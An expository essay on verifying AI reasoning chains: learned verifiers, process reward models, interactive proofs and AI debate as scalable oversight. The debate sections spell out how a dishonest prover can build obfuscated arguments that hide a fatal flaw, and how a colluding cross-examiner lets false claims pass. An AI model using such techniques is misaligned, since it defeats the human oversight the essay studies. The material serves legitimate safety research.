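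The number of examples per problem can be huge. With steps of ten words from a vocabulary of 50,000, there are about 10^47 possible steps, more than any computer could try. The theorem limits the number of reference solutions the learner needs but doesn't limit its computing time.

"Correct" here also means "matches a reference solution", so the verifier rejects a valid proof that uses different steps. If each problem has a single reference solution and there are few possible steps, a verifier that rejects at the first departure from that solution can be used to solve the problem without a prover. One can try each possible first step until the verifier accepts one, then each possible second step, and so on.

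The prover becomes useful again if the verifier only has to reject faulty chains once they are complete. Balcan and colleagues give the example of a logical formula that is true under exactly one assignment of true and false to its variables, where each step of the chain sets one variable. The verifier can check a complete assignment quickly, but if a standard conjecture in complexity theory holds, no efficient algorithm can find the correct assignment for every such formula.

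### When there are too many solutions to list

Most mathematical problems have too many valid chains to list. In the harder version of the theory, the learner therefore gets one random correct chain per training problem, and the verifier may reject a fraction η of the correct chains.

The learner can still succeed by keeping every candidate that accepts all the examples, and accepting a new chain only if all these candidates do. The perfect candidate is always among them, so this unanimous verifier never accepts a faulty chain, on any problem. The examples are needed only to stop it from rejecting too many correct chains, but the number the theorem requires is now proportional to |H| instead of its logarithm. With a million candidates, η = 10%, ε = 1% and δ = 5%, that is about 693 million chains instead of 1,700.

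Balcan and colleagues prove that no learner can avoid this in general. Take a single problem and sort all possible chains into 1,000 groups of about equal size. One group is faulty, and the learner doesn't know which. For each group, one candidate verifier rejects that group and accepts everything else. Since the learner sees only correct chains, each example rules out at most one group as the faulty one. After 250 examples, at least 750 groups could still be faulty. To accept half of the correct chains, the verifier has to accept chains from about 250 of these remaining groups, and the faulty group is among those 250 with probability at least one third.

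Some classes have enough structure to avoid the problem. Suppose the candidates differ only in which of 20 axioms they permit, so there are about a million of them. The learner can list the axioms it has seen in correct chains and accept any chain that uses only those. The number of examples it needs is then proportional to the number of axioms. This works because the class is closed under intersection, meaning that for any two candidates, H also contains the one that accepts exactly the chains both accept. It is unclear whether the standards of ordinary mathematical prose have any such structure.

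### Counting mistakes instead of drawing samples

In the construction with 1,000 groups, a single labelled faulty chain would be enough to resolve the problem. *Verify to Amplify* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2026), which also appeared as *Online Learnability of Chain-of-Thought Verifiers*, studies a verifier that learns from such mistakes. The paper assumes no fixed distribution, so an adversary can choose each problem and chain after seeing all the verifier's earlier answers. The verifier predicts where the first faulty step is, an expert reveals the true position, and the verifier updates itself.

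Let y be the true position of the first faulty step and ŷ the verifier's answer, with ∞ standing for "no fault".

- A soundness mistake is ŷ > y: the verifier places the fault too late or misses it.
- A completeness mistake is ŷ < y: the verifier rejects a step that was still correct.

If the fault is at step 10, a verifier that answers "step 14" makes a soundness mistake, even though it rejects the chain, and one that answers "step 3" makes a completeness mistake. The theory counts these mistakes over the whole sequence, so its results are totals rather than rates.

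If soundness and completeness mistakes are equally bad, the verifier can follow the majority of the candidates that have made no mistake so far. Each mistake eliminates at least half of those remaining, so with a million candidates the verifier makes at most 19 mistakes. A verifier that must never make a soundness mistake may have to make 999,999 completeness mistakes.

The trade-off theorem covers the cases in between. The adversary's questions form a tree. Each question is a partial chain whose last step is in doubt, with one branch for "the step is faulty" and one for "the step is correct". The adversary always reveals the opposite of the verifier's answer, so the first branch means a soundness mistake and the second a completeness mistake. The answers along every path must agree with some candidate in H, or the adversary would contradict itself. For a limit of k soundness mistakes, the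 soundness-completeness Littlestone dimension is the largest m for which some tree has at least m questions on every path with no more than k soundness mistakes. By the theorem, a verifier can guarantee at most k soundness mistakes and at most m mistakes in total, and the adversary can force m mistakes on any deterministic verifier that keeps to the same limit.

For a finite class, Balcan and colleagues also give a general upper limit on m. Working it out for a million candidates shows how much a small budget can help:

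| Soundness mistakes allowed | Mistakes in total, at most |
|---|---|
| 0 | 999,999 |
| 1 | 1,413 |
| 2 | 181 |
| 3 | 70 |
| 18 or more | 19 |

How much it helps to allow soundness mistakes depends on the class of candidates. Suppose there are 1,000 possible steps, exactly one is faulty, and the class has a candidate for each possibility. A verifier that may not make any soundness mistakes has to reject each step until the expert has confirmed it, so it can wrongly reject 999 steps. A verifier that may make one soundness mistake can accept every step until the expert corrects it. The correction identifies the faulty step, so the verifier makes only one mistake in total. For puzzles with a hidden list of legal moves, allowing soundness mistakes doesn't help, because the cautious verifier is already optimal.

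### Strengthening a weak prover

A good verifier can also make a poor prover useful. Suppose a prover finds a correct next step with probability 1/2, given that the steps so far are correct. It completes a 20-step chain about once in a million attempts. If a perfect verifier checks each step, the prover can retry a step until it passes. With up to twelve tries per step, it completes more than 99% of chains.

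Balcan and colleagues prove a version of this for a learned verifier. They call a prover α-good on a problem if, after any correct partial chain, its next step is correct with probability at least α. Several provers can work together if at least one meets this condition at each step. For example, one might handle the algebra and another the geometry. The combined system outputs either a chain or "I don't know".

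Let γ be the share of problems on which the provers are α-good. Training succeeds with probability at least 1 − δ. If it does, the system outputs a faulty chain on at most a share ε_s of problems and "I don't know" on at most a share (1 − γ) + ε_c + ε_s + δ. The learner chooses a total error ε, which the theorem divides between ε_s and ε_c in proportion to the verifier's limits on soundness and completeness mistakes. For example, if these limits are 1 and 99 and ε is 10%, the system outputs faulty chains on at most 0.1% of problems. If the verifier never makes soundness mistakes, this bound is zero.

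The condition on the provers requires every correct partial chain to have a correct continuation, so a valid step with no such continuation must count as incorrect. The expert who labels the training steps therefore has to judge whether each step makes progress as well as whether it is valid.

The verifier also has to train on how the prover responds to its verdicts. Balcan and colleagues construct a prover that changes its behaviour once the verifier has rejected a correct step. After that, it proposes one particular faulty step, hidden among many correct ones, half of the time. This behaviour never appears in transcripts of the prover working with a perfect verifier, because a perfect verifier never rejects a correct step. A verifier trained on m such transcripts either rejects correct steps at a substantial rate or has a soundness error of order d/m, where d is the VC dimension of the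 class. Interactive training reduces the soundness error to roughly 1/m.

### What holds against a prover in training

The simple verifier's guarantee fails as soon as the prover adapts, but the trustable verifier's guarantee still holds because it covers all chains at once. On a problem where this verifier is reliable, it would reject every faulty chain, so a prover gains nothing from extra attempts, a private copy of the verifier or training against it.

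The prover must not choose the problems. If ε is 1%, a prover that can pick from 1,000 problems will have about ten on which the verifier may be unreliable. The unanimous verifier accepts no faulty chain on any problem, so it is safe even if the prover chooses. However, it may reject almost everything if the problems change.

The online theory's limits on mistakes also hold against an adaptive adversary. But somebody has to supply the right answer after every chain, which is hard when readers can't solve the problems themselves. Even if the verifier is limited to one soundness mistake, that mistake could be on the chain that matters most. The result about weak provers covers a prover that reacts to verdicts within one problem and starts afresh with the next. If the prover keeps training after the verifier is finished, the verifier's error rates may no longer apply.

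All these guarantees assume that H contains a perfect verifier. Without one, the unanimous verifier can accept faulty chains. For trustable verifiers, Balcan and colleagues then prove only that the learned verifier's share of unreliable problems is at most ε above that of the best verifier in H. A problem is unreliable if the verifier accepts even one faulty chain for it, among all possible chains. A neural network that reads ordinary prose might well accept such a chain for most problems, and a prover in training would be searching for it.

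### Process reward models

In practice, developers use process reward models, which are language models trained to score each step of a chain. Hunter Lightman and colleagues reported in 2023 that feedback on steps worked better than feedback on final answers alone. Developers now use these models' scores to choose among finished solutions, guide a search through partial ones, and train provers.

The scores don't always measure whether a step is valid. Balcan and colleagues note that many recent models estimate the probability that a partial chain can still become a fully correct one. Others estimate the chance of eventually reaching the right answer, which can be high just after a false step if the prover usually recovers. The first-fault bound requires checking the step itself.

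The usual test of such a check is ProcessBench, a 2024 collection of mathematical solutions with the first faulty step marked. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) describes the benchmark's two accuracies, which are how often a model finds the exact first faulty step in a faulty chain and how often it recognises a correct chain as correct. The headline score, F1, is their harmonic mean.

Zhang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *GPRM*, published in November, compare many models on this test. Their own 14-billion-parameter model, GPRM-14B, has the best score of the process reward models, with an average F1 of 75.8. Math-Shepherd, an early model of this kind, reaches 31.5. But o1-mini, a general reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2024, scores 87.9 when simply asked to judge the chains. Newer general models may do better still. The accuracies, in per cent, are:

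| Source of problems | o1-mini, faulty chains | o1-mini, correct chains | GPRM-14B, faulty chains | GPRM-14B, correct chains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school level) | 88.9 | 97.9 | 62.3 | 93.4 |
| MATH (competitions) | 83.5 | 95.1 | 72.2 | 88.0 |
| OlympiadBench | 80.2 | 95.6 | 70.8 | 77.4 |
| Omni-MATH (olympiad level) | 74.8 | 91.7 | 72.5 | 78.3 |

This comparison groups the chains by the source of the problem, not by length. The accuracy of o1-mini on faulty chains falls as the problems get harder, but harder problems may also have longer solutions, so the table doesn't show how much of the drop is due to length. In *Graph of Verification*, Fang, Zhang and colleagues argue that a model which judges a whole chain at once gets worse at spotting local flaws as the chain grows. Their method maps which statements depend on which, checks each statement after those it depends on, and stops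 at the first failure. For loosely written prose it checks whole paragraphs, because splitting such text into single inferences is unreliable.

A verifier can fail on ProcessBench without accepting a faulty chain. In one analysis by Zhang and colleagues, a scorer that couldn't see later steps found the first error in 49.2% of cases, put it in the wrong place in 37.6% and missed it entirely in 13.2%. A verifier that rejects a faulty chain for the wrong reason still protects the reader, so the chain soundness error on such a test can be much lower than the failure rate.

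Showing the scorer the later steps reduced the misplaced errors to 15.7%. Zhang and colleagues attribute the reduction largely to chains that explore a doubtful idea and then correct it. Showing later steps is sensible for honest chains, but it gives a hostile prover another way to hide a fault, by writing later steps that make it look harmless. The rate e would then have to hold for everything the prover might write after the faulty step, as well as before it.

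Some scores are also slightly inflated because the cut-off below which a step counts as faulty is chosen using test data. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) follows the benchmark's own procedure and uses the cut-off that gives the best F1 on the GSM8K part of the test. Labelled steps remain hard to replace. In *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026), a model trained on automatically generated labels had a very low F1, and the model with the best overall result used additional large-scale step labels.

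ProcessBench is a fixed set of chains, so a score on it is at best evidence for a simple verifier. Even without a hostile prover, the score may not carry over to other subjects. *LSR-Ben* (2026) extends this kind of test to nine areas of logical and scientific reasoning. Zhang and colleagues tested their model, which had trained on mathematics, on records of AI agents carrying out tasks such as online shopping. It found the earliest mistake in 54% of the records, while GPT-4.1, when asked directly, found it in 28%.

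## Provers with limited computing power

A prover in training searches for wrong chains that the verifier, Arthur, accepts, but its computing power limits the search. This limit could protect Arthur, because a deceptive chain does no harm if no prover can find it, but it could also make him useless, because an honest prover may be unable to find the chain that would convince him.

### Three claims about soundness

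A soundness error of 1% means different things depending on which provers it covers:

- Every possible prover: no prover gets a wrong answer accepted with probability above 1%, however powerful it is. Each sum-check bound is of this kind, and the trustable verifier of Balcan and colleagues aims at it.
- Every efficient prover: no prover that runs in polynomial time does better than 1%. Arthur might accept some wrong certificates, but finding them would take too long.
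- The tested prover: the Morgana that somebody trained or ran fooled Arthur on 1% of the test problems.

A bound that holds against every possible prover also holds against every efficient one, including any adversary that researchers can run. Testing one such adversary gives only a lower limit on the best efficient prover's success. If Morgana fools Arthur on 1% of the problems, the best efficient prover would fool him on at least 1% of them. A larger test set gives a more precise estimate for this Morgana but doesn't show what a better one could do.

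Interactive arguments only need to be sound against efficient provers. *Is it Easier to Prove Theorems that are Guaranteed to be True?* (2019) defines this as requiring a cheating prover's chance of success to shrink faster than any inverse power of the input's length. This must hold for every polynomial-time prover, even one with stored information for each input length.

Hash functions can protect against provers with limited computing power. SHA-256 turns a file of any length into 256 bits. There are more files than 256-bit strings, so some files must share a hash, but the standard search for two such files takes about 2^128 tries. Publishing a file's hash therefore commits a prover to that file in practice, although a prover with unlimited computing power could swap in another file with the same hash.

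If Arthur only reads a chain and decides, this weaker kind of soundness is no easier to achieve. If he would accept some wrong chain, then a program that only prints that chain is an efficient prover, however long it would take to find the chain. Cryptographers avoid this problem by having the verifier first make a random choice, such as picking one hash function from a large family, so that a stored answer is useless. A fixed neural network that makes no such choice can only be sound against particular search methods and budgets.

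Wäldchen and colleagues measure error rates on test data because they consider modern networks too complex for guarantees based on a realistic number of training samples. The soundness error they measure therefore applies only to the Morgana they tested. The relative success rate α corrects for this by comparing her success at finding convincing features with Merlin's. Suppose Merlin always finds a convincing feature when there is one and Morgana finds it half the time. If she fools Arthur on 1% of the pictures in a class, about 2% of them contain a feature that could fool him. The correction works because Morgana needs the same features that Merlin uses.

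### What an honest prover can afford

Completeness guarantees only that some honest prover exists. In the sum-check protocol with 100 variables, an honest prover that sums the values directly must add about 10^30 of them. At 10^18 additions per second, this would take 40,000 years. The general protocol behind IP = PSPACE also requires an exponential-time prover, as the journal abstract of *Constant-round interactive proofs for delegating computation* states.

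*Delegating Computation* (Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum, 2017; first presented in 2008) describes a doubly efficient protocol, in which the honest prover runs in polynomial time and the verifier's time is nearly proportional to the length of the input. The honest prover can therefore run on an ordinary computer, and a client could use the protocol to check a server's result without repeating the whole computation. Soundness still holds against every possible prover.

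The protocol treats the computation as a circuit with layers of simple operations, where each layer uses the results of the one below. The values in each layer define a polynomial.

1. The server states the output, which is a claim about the top layer's polynomial.
2. The client and server run the sum-check protocol, which reduces this claim to one about the next layer's polynomial at a random point.
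3. They repeat this for each layer until they reach the input.
4. The client has the input, so it can calculate the last value itself.

As in sum-check itself, a server that starts with a false claim has to keep defending false claims unless it gets lucky.

For example, multiplying two matrices with 1,000 rows and columns takes a billion multiplications, but the input has only two million numbers. The circuit can be shallow, with one layer of multiplications and ten layers that add the products in pairs. According to the theorem as Mašková (2024) states it in a handout on the paper, the verifier's time is the input length times a polynomial in the circuit's depth and the logarithm of its size. An honest prover always succeeds, and a cheating one succeeds with probability at most 1/2, which repetition can reduce. The circuit also has to follow a simple pattern, so that the verifier doesn't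 have to read all of it. (For this particular task, the random-vector check is simpler.)

Checking a deep circuit takes a long time. If each of a billion steps needs the result of the one before, the circuit has about a billion layers and the verifier saves no work. *Constant-Round Interactive Proofs for Delegating Computation* (Reingold, Rothblum and Rothblum, 2016) solves this problem for computations that take polynomial time and use little memory. Its protocol uses a constant number of rounds, and the verifier's time is almost linear in the input length. Oded Goldreich notes that earlier work of this kind gave only arguments, which are sound against provers with limited computing power, whereas this protocol is sound against every prover.

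The honest prover has to do some extra work. *Essentially optimal interactive certificates in linear algebra* (2014) puts the prover's work in circuit protocols at a constant or logarithmic factor above the computation itself. For a billion operations, the logarithmic factor is about 30 (in base 2), multiplied by a constant that the formula doesn't specify.

In the conference version of their paper, Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum also construct short certificates that need no conversation. These are sound only against efficient provers. They rely on private information retrieval, a cryptographic method for looking up a database entry without revealing which one. The verifier hides its random challenges in a public key, and the prover answers them without learning what they are. If someone finds an efficient way to break the retrieval scheme, the guarantee no longer holds.

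All these protocols prove that a given program produces a given output. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) mentions "proofs of inference", which certify that an answer came from a particular model. A company could similarly prove that a checking model had accepted a chain, so the reader wouldn't need to run that model. But this wouldn't change the model's error rate e. To certify the chain itself, someone would have to write the rules for a valid step as a program.

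### Models trained to prove their answers

In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (later published as *A Theory for Worst-Case vs. Average-Case Guarantees for LLMs*), Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) train a language model to be the honest prover. Their Self-Proving model answers a problem and then responds to a verifier's questions about that answer.

The verifier V is an ordinary program. People write it by hand for one task and prove that it accepts any wrong answer with probability at most ε_s. This limit holds for every problem and every prover, even one with unlimited computing power and a copy of V's code. V must also use less computation than the honest prover, since otherwise it could solve the problem without help.

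The model's own performance is an average. It is Self-Proving with error ε_p if

P(V accepts the model's answer) ≥ 1 − ε_p

where the problem is a random draw from a fixed distribution. The two errors together limit how often the model is wrong. V accepts right answers with probability at most 1 and wrong ones with probability at most ε_s, so

P(V accepts) ≤ P(right answer) + ε_s × P(wrong answer) ≤ P(right answer) + ε_s

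and therefore

P(right answer) ≥ 1 − ε_s − ε_p.

If ε_s is 1% and ε_p is 10%, at least 89% of the model's answers are right. The same inequalities also imply that, on average, at most about 0.11% of the answers V accepts from this model are wrong. If the reader knows nothing about the model, only the ε_s limit applies, and a model that is always wrong could still get up to 1% of its answers accepted.

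Amit and colleagues point out that completeness covers only the honest prover. V may therefore reject a proof from a trained model that closely imitates this prover but makes a single mistake. For this reason, they train the model specifically to get its proofs accepted.

In Transcript Learning, the model learns to reproduce the prover's side of conversations that V accepted. It sees V's questions but doesn't learn to write them. The method needs a supply of accepted conversations, so an honest prover usually has to exist already. In *Self-proving LLM (contd.)*, their notes on a lecture by Paradise, Zhao and Kang (2026) explain why a trained model may still be worthwhile. An honest prover has to handle even the hardest problems, whereas the model only has to handle typical ones and may take less computation to run.

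Another way to get training examples is to start with the solution. For a large prime p, finding the factors of p − 1 is usually hard. One can instead choose the factors, multiply them, add 1, and test whether the result is prime. For example, 2 × 3 × 5 × 7 + 1 = 211, which is prime, and the factors of 210 are already known. Amit and colleagues warn that the model may then learn patterns specific to the program that generated the problems instead of a method that works on other problems.

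Transcript Learning provably succeeds under certain conditions, one of which is that the training objective is concave, with no misleading local peaks. This is generally false for neural networks. The number of examples the theorem requires grows with the square of the proof's length. The objective is the probability that the model reproduces an entire accepted conversation. If it gets each word fragment right with probability 0.999, it reproduces 1,000 fragments with probability 0.37 and 10,000 with probability 0.00005. V may also accept other proofs of the same answer, so these figures can understate how often it accepts the model's proofs.

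Reinforcement Learning from Verifier Feedback needs no honest prover. The model interacts with V, and training makes the interactions that V accepted more likely. If V accepts nothing at the start, the model learns nothing, so developers usually begin with some Transcript Learning. Amit and colleagues regard reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, now a common way to train language models, as an implementation of this method.

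Unlike training against a learned verifier, this cannot raise the soundness error, because ε_s already covers every prover that training could produce.

### Proving a greatest common divisor

Amit and colleagues tested their methods on a simple task: finding the largest whole number that divides two given numbers. For 212 and 159 it is 53. The prover sends the answer y together with two whole numbers a and b, and V checks that

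- y = a × 212 + b × 159, and
- y divides both 212 and 159.

The honest prover can send a = 1 and b = −1, since 212 − 159 = 53. Any number that divides both 212 and 159 also divides a × 212 + b × 159, which equals y, so no common divisor can be larger than y. The other check confirms that y is itself a common divisor. A wrong answer always fails at least one check, so ε_s is zero.

The researchers trained small transformers, with 6.3 million parameters, on pairs of numbers up to 10,000 and tested them on 1,000 new pairs.

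| Training | Right answers | Accepted proofs |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | none attempted |
| Transcript Learning | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| Transcript Learning, then verifier feedback | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Transcript Learning with intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

With plain Transcript Learning, the model gave a correct answer but failed to prove it on 38.5% of the pairs. V rejected 39.7% of the model's answers, and only about 3% of the rejected answers were wrong. A rejection is therefore very weak evidence that the answer is wrong.

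Verifier feedback helped but was slow. The run took four million training iterations and more than a month on one graphics processor, while the versions with intermediate steps took about 75 minutes each. (The paper's text gives 79.3% where its table has 78.3%.)

The intermediate steps came from Euclid's algorithm, the standard method for this task. The model learned to write the first few steps before its proof, and a simple program removed them before the output reached V. These steps are a reasoning chain that helps the prover and needs no checking. The model also proved answers for more pairs than the algorithm could finish within the number of steps shown in training, so it did more than copy the algorithm.

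This approach already works for some long chains. Amit and colleagues note that models that write Lean proofs are also Self-Proving models, with Lean as the verifier. However, each new task needs its own verifier and, with present methods, its own trained model. Gozon and Tian list further obstacles, including the ambiguity of everyday questions. The general IP = PSPACE protocol also requires the prover to send polynomial coefficients, which look nothing like the text language models learn from. It is also unclear how anyone could write a program that reads ordinary arguments and prove that program sound against every prover.

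### Arguments with a flaw nobody can find

If the verifier can't check everything, a second prover might point out the first prover's mistakes, as in debate. Each debater supports an answer with smaller claims, and the two dispute one of these claims at the next stage. Eventually they reach a claim that the judge can check.

Barnes and Christiano (2020), in *Debate update*, tested this with people debating physics questions and found a problem they couldn't fix. A dishonest debater can often make an obfuscated argument, which contains a serious error that neither side can locate. The honest debater knows that the conclusion is wrong but can only object that each step has a small chance of being wrong.

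Their illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two primes and that nobody had managed to factor. The question is whether it has any prime factors other than itself. The honest debater uses a test that can recognise a composite number without finding its factors, and supports the answer with two claims:

1. A certain lemma is true.
2. The lemma implies that the test is always right when it calls a number composite.

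The dishonest debater picks a number X and argues that RSA-2048 has no prime factors:

1. It has no prime factor below X.
2. It has no prime factor above X.

At least one of these claims is false, but if X is well chosen, the honest debater can't tell which. Anyone who could always tell could find a factor by halving the range at most 2,048 times. The dishonest debater can likewise claim that one of the steps in the honest argument must be wrong but that it is impossible to say which.

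The judge can't easily tell the dishonest argument from the honest one. If the dishonest debater keeps splitting the range, 20 rounds produce about a million pieces, and at most two of them contain a prime factor. A randomly chosen claim is therefore almost certain to be true, and in the honest argument every claim is true.

Barnes and Christiano don't think this particular example would defeat a debate. The honest debater could argue that a mistake in the proof of a primality test would be relatively easy to find, whereas factoring is hard, so the failure to find a mistake means more in one case than in the other. But they also give a general construction in formal logic. Suppose a debater wants to defend a false statement F and picks some statement A that seems about 50% likely to be true. The debater then claims:

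1. A is true.
2. A implies F.

Because F is false, exactly one of these claims is false, and which one depends on whether A is true. The debater can then pick another uncertain statement B and support the claim that A is true with "B implies A" and "if B implies A, then A is true". If A is true, both of these are true. If A is false, exactly one of them is false, depending on whether B is true. The debater can split the other claim in the same way. After ten levels there are 1,024 claims, only one of which is false, and the debater doesn't know which one.

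The debater repeatedly chooses a claim that is probably true if the answer is right and has an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. Each claim must also sound like something an honest debater would use. Barnes and Christiano believed they could do this for all the physics questions they were studying, including one about icebergs and one about a ball on a string.

Honest arguments may be just as long and fragile. Two honest arguments in Barnes and Christiano's post had around 30 claims each with less than half of the argument written out. To favour the honest side, the judge would often have needed at least 99% confidence in a single claim, a requirement they call "probably unreasonable".

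They conclude that a judge can trust an argument only if random checks would expose its flaws. The argument must either be short enough for the judge to find a single flaw or robust enough to hold despite a few flaws. If the debaters have unlimited computing power, their earlier protocol could in theory settle any question in PSPACE. If the debaters are limited to polynomial time, they think it can settle only questions in MA, the class of problems with Merlin-Arthur proofs.

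This is less of a loss for a reasoning chain, which is already a written certificate. If Arthur can check all 1,024 claims in the logic example, he finds the false one, and the first-fault bound applies. He can be misled when the chain is too long to read in full or contains steps he can't check, such as a claim that an enormous range contains no prime factor. If he trusts such steps because they are usually true, his error rate e for a false one could be close to 1. If he rejects every step he can't check, he avoids this error but also rejects many honest chains.

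### Why equally strong provers are not enough

In the RSA example, the debaters may have identical computers, but the dishonest one only has to pick a number to make the argument, while the honest one has to factor RSA-2048 to find the flaw. Doubling the honest debater's computing power would hardly help.

For the classifier, α compares two provers at the same task. Morgana should succeed on a definite set of pictures, those that contain one of Merlin's convincing features. A step-wise version would need something in place of this set, and it isn't obvious what.

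One possible measure is Morgana's rate of getting false steps accepted divided by Merlin's rate of getting true steps accepted. Both rates can be measured, but we can't tell from Merlin's true steps which false steps Morgana has missed. She may do badly because Arthur is hard to fool, or because she never learned to hide a flaw where nobody can find it. The ratio would be low in either case, but Arthur is safe only in the first.

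One could also measure how often an opponent finds the fault that a prover has hidden. In the RSA example, the opponent can only guess which half of the range to dispute and is right about half the time. It has to guess correctly at every level, so a step-wise α of 0.5, which may look acceptable, leaves only about a one-in-a-million chance of finding the fault after 20 levels. α shrinks in much the same way when it multiplies along a chain.

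Measuring this rate on ordinary mistakes would greatly overestimate it. An opponent might find 95% of careless errors but do no better than chance when a prover has deliberately made the two halves look equally plausible. A useful lower bound on a step-wise α would have to cover such cases after every possible history. The debate protocols in the next section instead add assumptions that rule out some of these arguments.

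### Whether deceptive chains are hard to make

Limited computing power may also restrain the dishonest prover, because finding the best deceptive features is NP-hard by Wäldchen's hardness theorem. A similar result for chains would be valuable, because if Morgana can't construct convincing wrong chains, it matters less that an honest opponent couldn't find their flaws.

But the RSA and logic constructions require almost no search, because the dishonest debater picks a number or an uncertain statement and never needs to know where the flaw is. A prover that writes its own claims is also much freer than the theorem's conspirators, who can only select features from a dataset, and it can succeed without finding the best possible deception.

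The problem may be less serious outside such constructions. A claim about factors in an arbitrary range looks strange, and in many subjects it may be hard to find claims that are uncertain, relevant and natural. A reader of the post asked whether other experts had tried to find the flaws in the physics arguments, and the reply was that nobody had tested this systematically. So the evidence that such arguments are generally easy to make comes from only a few questions and a small group of debaters.

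Even if experts find an argument suspicious, they may be unable to convince the judge. The replies under the post give the example of an expert who has solved many physics problems and feels that one approach will become messy. This feeling may be reliable, but the expert can't easily turn it into steps that a layperson can check.

The hardness reply therefore seems weak for chains whose steps Arthur can't check himself. To support it, researchers could take problems with known answers and train a Morgana to write chains for wrong answers, including chains built by the recipe above. They would then measure how often Arthur accepts these chains as they get longer and as Morgana's computing budget grows. If her success rate stopped rising well before her budget reached Merlin's, that would be some evidence that deception is hard. They would also need to measure how often an opponent with the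 same budget finds the hidden flaw. Finally, they should repeat the tests with new adversaries that played no part in Arthur's training, since he may have learned to resist only the one he trained against.

Such tests would still cover only the adversaries someone had tried. A guarantee against all efficient provers would need a proof that anyone who can make Arthur accept wrong chains can also solve a problem widely believed to be hard. The short certificates of Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum have such a guarantee, because a prover that could forge them efficiently could also break the retrieval scheme. It is unclear which hard problem such a proof could rely on when Arthur is a neural network reading prose.

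## Protocols that assume structure in the reasoning

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate between two provers in 2018 as a way to oversee AI systems whose work is too complicated for people to judge directly. Suppose the provers disagree about a calculation of a million steps. One states the intermediate result at the halfway point, the other says which half contains the mistake, and they continue with that half. After 20 rounds, one step is left for the verifier to check. But the 2018 proposal doesn't limit the provers' computing power, and the honest prover may need exponential time to win.

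### Doubly-efficient debate

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents protocols in which the honest prover needs only polynomial time. The motivating case is a language model that drafts long legal contracts. A misplaced comma can cost millions, but having experts read every draft in full is too expensive.

These protocols treat human judgement as an oracle. The provers and the verifier can ask it whether a clause is clear, for example, but they can't inspect how it reaches its answer. The task is a set of written instructions for what to ask and how to combine the answers. Following these instructions takes T steps and produces a transcript with one entry per step.

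The simplest protocol assumes that the oracle always gives the same answer to the same question. Prover A claims that the instructions lead to "yes", and prover B disputes it.

1. A writes out the whole transcript.
2. B names an entry that it says is wrong, along with the earlier entries on which it depends.
3. The verifier reads only those entries and checks that one step, asking the oracle if the step calls for a judgement. It accepts A's claim if the step is correct.

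A can write the correct transcript if the claim is true, leaving B no wrong entry to name. If the claim is false, the transcript must contain a wrong entry, which B can find by following the instructions itself. An honest prover needs time proportional to T log T. The verifier needs time proportional to m log T, where m is the length of a question to the oracle, and the number of human judgements doesn't grow with T.

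As in the first-fault bound, an argument for a false claim must contain a faulty step. Here B searches for that step, so the verifier doesn't have to check the others. The protocol is therefore sound against every A, but only while B plays honestly. If B overlooks the fault or colludes with A, it names a correct step, and the verifier accepts the false claim.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect training to make the provers honest. The two provers play a zero-sum game, and the side with the right answer always has a winning strategy that it has enough compute to run. This is a good reason for the design, but it doesn't prove that training will find the strategy. Honesty matters more after training, because people then stop judging the debates and trust A's answer as long as B doesn't object.

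The protocol avoids obfuscated arguments by requiring that the oracle be able to judge every step. A claim that an enormous range contains no prime factor wouldn't qualify. The theorem therefore covers only answers that a person could have verified by reading the whole transcript, given enough time. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this a key limitation. They leave open whether another model could handle computations without such a transcript while keeping the honest prover's work feasible.

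In the version closest to a reasoning chain, A proposes a solution and an argument for it, and the instructions are then to check that argument step by step. The theorem limits the honest prover's running time only after the prover has the argument. It excludes the time needed to find the argument, which may be far longer.

### Noisy judgement

People disagree, so only 75% of them may answer "yes" to the same question, and an entry in the transcript is not simply right or wrong. A could misstate each probability by about 1/T, which is hard to notice at any one step but may change the outcome considerably over T steps.

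Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore assume that the computation is K-Lipschitz. Let O be the real oracle and O' any other. If their probabilities of answering "yes" differ by at most δ on every question, the probability that the whole computation ends in "yes" must change by less than K × δ. Each round then adds one entry to the transcript:

1. A states the probability p that the next entry is 1, given the entries on which it depends.
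2. A and B each supply a random number between 0 and 1, using separate copies of the models so that neither number can depend on the other. They add the numbers and drop any whole part, which gives a uniformly random result if at least one of them chose at random.
3. The entry is 1 if the result is at most p, and 0 otherwise.
4. B may stop the debate and dispute p. The verifier then puts the question to the oracle many times and rejects A's claim if the average is too far from p.

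If B never objects, the last entry determines the outcome. The verifier accepts a true claim with probability at least 3/5 and a false one with probability at most 2/5, and repeating the debate widens the gap. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) calls B a cross-examiner and describes the protocol as valuable because it extends oversight to computations the verifier couldn't carry out itself.

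An honest prover now needs time proportional to K²T log T, and the verifier's oracle queries grow with K². Every T-step computation satisfies the condition for some K of order T, so the assumption only helps when K is well below √T.

In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' example, a researcher asks for a review of studies on whether caffeine helps students learn. A leaves out one study and estimates a probability of 3/4 that a person would find a clear flaw in that study's method. B objects, and the verifier sends the question to human raters. A wins if the share who see the flaw is close enough to 3/4.

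"Close enough" is very strict. With K = 1, the published constants allow a difference of less than 1/600 and require about 20 million ratings of that one question. The theorem is about how the required work grows, and a sharper analysis could lower the constants. The team's own Lean version also uses different ones. Still, the number of judgements can be impractically large even if it doesn't grow with the length of the argument.

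The oracle also sets the standard of correctness. If most people misjudge a certain kind of step, an honest prover has to predict their mistake, and the debate ends with the answer that people would have reached by judging every step themselves. Debate therefore doesn't remove the step error e from the first-fault bound. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* points out that the verifier in the theory of debate is an algorithm that consults a few human judgements, not a person who runs the checks. Brown-Cohen and colleagues ask whether their theorems could hold with an oracle that is wrong on some questions, or with provers that predict human judgement only approximately.

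### Why proofs about human judgement must relativise

A theorem relativises if it remains true when all parties can query the same oracle. The debate theorems do, but IP = PSPACE doesn't.

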